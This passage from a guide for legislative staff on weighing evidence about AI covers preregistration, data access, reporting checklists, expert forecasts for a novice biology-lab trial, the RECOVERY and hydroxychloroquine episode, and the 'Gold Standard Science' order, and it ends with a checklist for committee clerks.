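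Bommasani argues that the International AI Safety Report should only summarise evidence, and that there is no established process for determining what AI researchers agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to run one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC takes nominations from governments and organisations, then chooses authors to balance expertise, region and discipline. Its working groups try to reach agreement through debate, without voting, and report any remaining disagreement in calibrated language. Several rounds of outside review follow.

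NeurIPS is large enough for this, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. It also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and company staff help to lead it. Bommasani acknowledges this, but thinks the conference can manage these conflicts as it manages those among its paper reviewers. I find this the weakest part of his case, because a conference can't hand off a statement about its own sponsors the way a reviewer can hand off a paper. The climate panel's history is a warning, since it worked for more than 20 years without a conflict-of-interest policy and adopted one in 2011, after an outside review. Machine-learning researchers are also experts on only part of most policy questions. They can judge whether a benchmark is sound, but biologists are also needed to judge whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory.

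### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means that researchers publish their main outcome and analysis plan before they collect the data. Without it they can measure many outcomes and announce the one that worked. If a treatment does nothing and a study measures k independent outcomes, then

chance of at least one significant result = 1 − 0.95^k

For ten outcomes this is 40%.

The best-known evidence comes from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, when researchers had begun to register their trials publicly, two (8%) did. In about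 half of the later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly, and researchers free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results could have presented that one instead.

The difference is too large to be chance, but registration may not explain all of it, because Kaplan and Irvin compared trials before and after a date and other things changed too. Heart patients were getting better standard care by 2000, including statins, so a new drug had less benefit to add. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether company co-funding or the use of placebos explained the change, and found that neither did.

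Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of these studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers from the same period. Researchers may choose this route for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap.

Someone still has to check published papers against their registered plans. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Researchers can also register a plan so vague that almost any result fits it, or register a plan after seeing the data.

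Some AI trials are registered, including the largest trial of novices in a biology laboratory, but companies rarely register tests of their own products. The closest equivalent in AI law is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish. A company can state in its framework, in advance, which test results would trigger which safeguards. The company can also rewrite the framework, so an aide should save a dated copy.

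### Data for outsiders, and reporting checklists

Even when researchers have registered a plan, reviewers need the data to check what they found. The clearest case for access involves oseltamivir, the flu drug that the World Health Organization recommended against H5N1. In 2009 reviewers working for Cochrane asked its maker, Roche, for the full reports of its trials. Roche promised them but took until 2013 to hand them over, and by then governments had spent billions on stockpiles. The reviewers found that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and found no evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Most people in the trials were otherwise healthy, so the results don't settle whether the drug saves people who are severely ill.

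Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published many of the reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it covers AI companies only where they run such services. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models, but outside scientists have no such right. A committee can get some of the benefit of outside access by asking a company to let one independent statistician see the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion the company can't edit.

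Reporting checklists are easier to adopt. Medical journals use one called CONSORT for randomised trials, and in 2020 an international group added 14 items for trials of AI, including the version of the algorithm and how people were meant to act on its output. In 2024 Alexander Martindale and colleagues checked 65 trials against the AI version. The typical trial met 90% of it, but the gaps included important details such as the algorithm's version and whether outsiders could access it. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required the checklist.

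NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for AI papers in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three-quarters. A 2025 proposal called STREAM lists what companies' model reports should include so that readers can judge a chemical or biological test, but developers choose whether to follow it. Checklists make bad studies easier to recognise but do not prevent them. Some researchers fill them in as a formality, so a clerk should ask for the page number beside each answer.

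### Forecasts before the results

People tend to find a result obvious once they have seen it. Collecting predictions beforehand prevents this, and shows whether a study has changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions for the novice biology trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

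| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 7% | 5% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but caution that the groups are small. That ranking holds for the completion rates but reverses for the relative effect of AI, because the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise completion by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. A headline about amateurs beating virologists would therefore depend on which measure the writer chose.

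The forecasters' risk estimates are more useful to a committee. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did \$1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others finished.

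These forecasters thought that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. A legislator who learns this before the next trial will find it harder to treat a positive result as proof of catastrophe, or a null one as proof of safety. Nobody can check the estimates, because one year without an outbreak is compatible with a risk of 0.3% and with one of 0.003%. The forecasts were closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers, which can produce agreement without evidence.

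Anyone running a trial could collect forecasts in the same way for little money. A sponsor could still abuse the method by picking forecasters who expect little, so that an ordinary result looks impressive. The remedy is to publish how the forecasters were chosen. For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would finish.

### Getting an answer in months

Supporters of quick action often say that good trials take too long. The COVID-19 pandemic supplied evidence on both sides.

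On 20 March 2020 Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille posted a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. They did not assign the drug at random. After six days, 14 of 20 treated patients (70%) had no detectable virus on a nose swab, against 2 of 16 untreated ones. The analysis left out six other treated patients, of whom three had gone to intensive care and one had died. If those six count as failures, the treated group's rate falls to 54%.

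President Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine the day after Gautret's paper appeared, and within eight days the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised it for some hospital patients. On 22 May, a paper in *The Lancet* linked the drug to more deaths, using data said to come from the records of 96,000 patients. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the records, refused to let auditors see them, and the journal retracted the paper within two weeks. Gautret's paper was not retracted until December 2024.

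A team at Oxford enrolled the first patient in the RECOVERY trial on 19 March. Doctors at 176 hospitals could enter patients through a short web form, and a computer then assigned each one to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which needs no judgement to record. All the drugs shared one protocol and one comparison group, so the team could add or drop a drug without starting again.

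On 5 June the team announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. Among patients given the drug, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug ten days later. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%, although the World Health Organization had advised against using steroids routinely.

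The trial's size made that finding possible. With 2,104 patients on dexamethasone and 4,321 on usual care, the standard error of the difference was about 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of 2.8 points could be distinguished from chance. In a study as small as the Marseille one, the standard error would have been about 15 points. Janet Woodcock and Kevin Bugin of the FDA later estimated that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

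The RECOVERY trial had advantages that AI research lacks, above all a single national health service and an outcome that could be measured within a month. But governments do introduce AI to large groups of people at once. When the UK gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot for three months, it could have randomly chosen who got a licence first and compared the two groups on set tasks. That would have cost little more than the pilot did.

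For biology, the METR post by a member of the novice trial's team suggests a trial similar to RECOVERY that keeps recruiting and adds new AI models as companies release them. According to the post, money is less of an obstacle than people assume, since the novice trial's \$1.9 million cost falls between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, \$0.4 million and \$2.9 million. But too few people can run such trials. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts will be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and there is no agreed definition of success.

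According to the post, twice-yearly trials make sense only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence has to come before release. Companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since the filters took months to develop.

Institutions can keep their summaries of research current by publishing living reviews, which are updated as new evidence appears. The World Health Organization did this with its COVID-19 drug guideline, publishing advice on steroids in September 2020 and adding other drugs as trial results came in. The International AI Safety Report has issued short updates between its annual editions. Updates to a living review can stop without notice when its funding ends, so a reader should check the date of the last literature search, which may be much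 older than the date on the web page.

### The "Gold Standard Science" order

People who want to dismiss evidence can also use rules like these. President Trump's executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science", signed on 23 May 2025, directs federal agencies to rely on science that meets nine criteria, such as being reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty, subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows. Tran and colleagues point out that the Biden administration had also told agencies to base decisions on the best available science, in a 2021 memorandum that the Trump administration withdrew.

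Supporters can point out that scientists had been asking for most of this for years. The order cites the difficulty of reproducing published results and several cases in which agencies allegedly used worst-case assumptions without saying so. Nearly every safeguard described above would help a study pass the nine tests.

Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it puts a senior appointee at each agency in charge of investigating violations, with power to correct the agency's scientific information and refer staff for discipline. No study passes all nine tests perfectly, so an official who dislikes a finding can always name one that it fails. Enforcement also looked uneven from the start. The administration released a report on children's health that same week, and the news outlet NOTUS soon found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report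 did not exist.

Requiring public data can exclude sound research. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to set aside studies whose underlying data were not public. The proposal would have threatened a Harvard study linking air pollution to early death, which relied on confidential health records. Independent researchers had been given those records in confidence and had confirmed the main result in 2000. The agency adopted a softer rule in January 2021, and a federal court threw it out within weeks.

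The same problem would arise with AI. Companies withhold the details of biological tests because publishing them could be dangerous. A rule that admits only public data would exclude those tests, along with most vendors' claims about productivity. If a trusted outsider checks the data in confidence, as happened with the Harvard study, institutions can still use the evidence without giving up scrutiny.

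Such rules are harder to abuse if reviewers downgrade weak evidence and give the reason, as GRADE users do, instead of excluding it. It also helps to apply the same test to the evidence for leaving things as they are. An official who rejects a study of AI's harms because it has not been replicated should also reject an unreplicated study of its benefits.

### A checklist for a committee clerk

When inviting a witness:

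1. Invite the person as a representative of their employer, unless there is a good reason not to.
2. Ask for all payments, free products, shares and advisory roles in the past 36 months from any organisation with an interest in the subject. Ask for "none" in writing if there are none.
3. Ask for a link to the original study behind every figure in the statement.

When the statement arrives:

4. Choose the three claims that matter most to the bill, and trace each one to the people who collected the data.
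5. For each, write down who took part, what the researchers compared, which AI system they used, when they ran the study, and the confidence interval.
6. Note whether the study is a preprint, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside has seen the data.
7. Compare the main outcome with the registered plan, if there is one.
8. Search for repeats, corrections and retractions, and note the date of the search.
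9. Email one critic of the study.

In the members' briefing:

10. Give each claim one sentence with its source, its date and its main weakness.
11. Rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, and write "we don't know" where that is the answer.
12. Apply the same standard to the claims on both sides.

At the hearing:

13. Give members one question for each witness, such as "Who outside the company has checked this?"
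14. Record any offer of private evidence as evidence the committee has not seen.

Afterwards:

15. Send written questions about any claim that still has no source.
16. Attach corrections to the record, and tell every office that received the original briefing.
17. Put a date in the calendar, no more than six months ahead, to search again before anyone reuses the figures.
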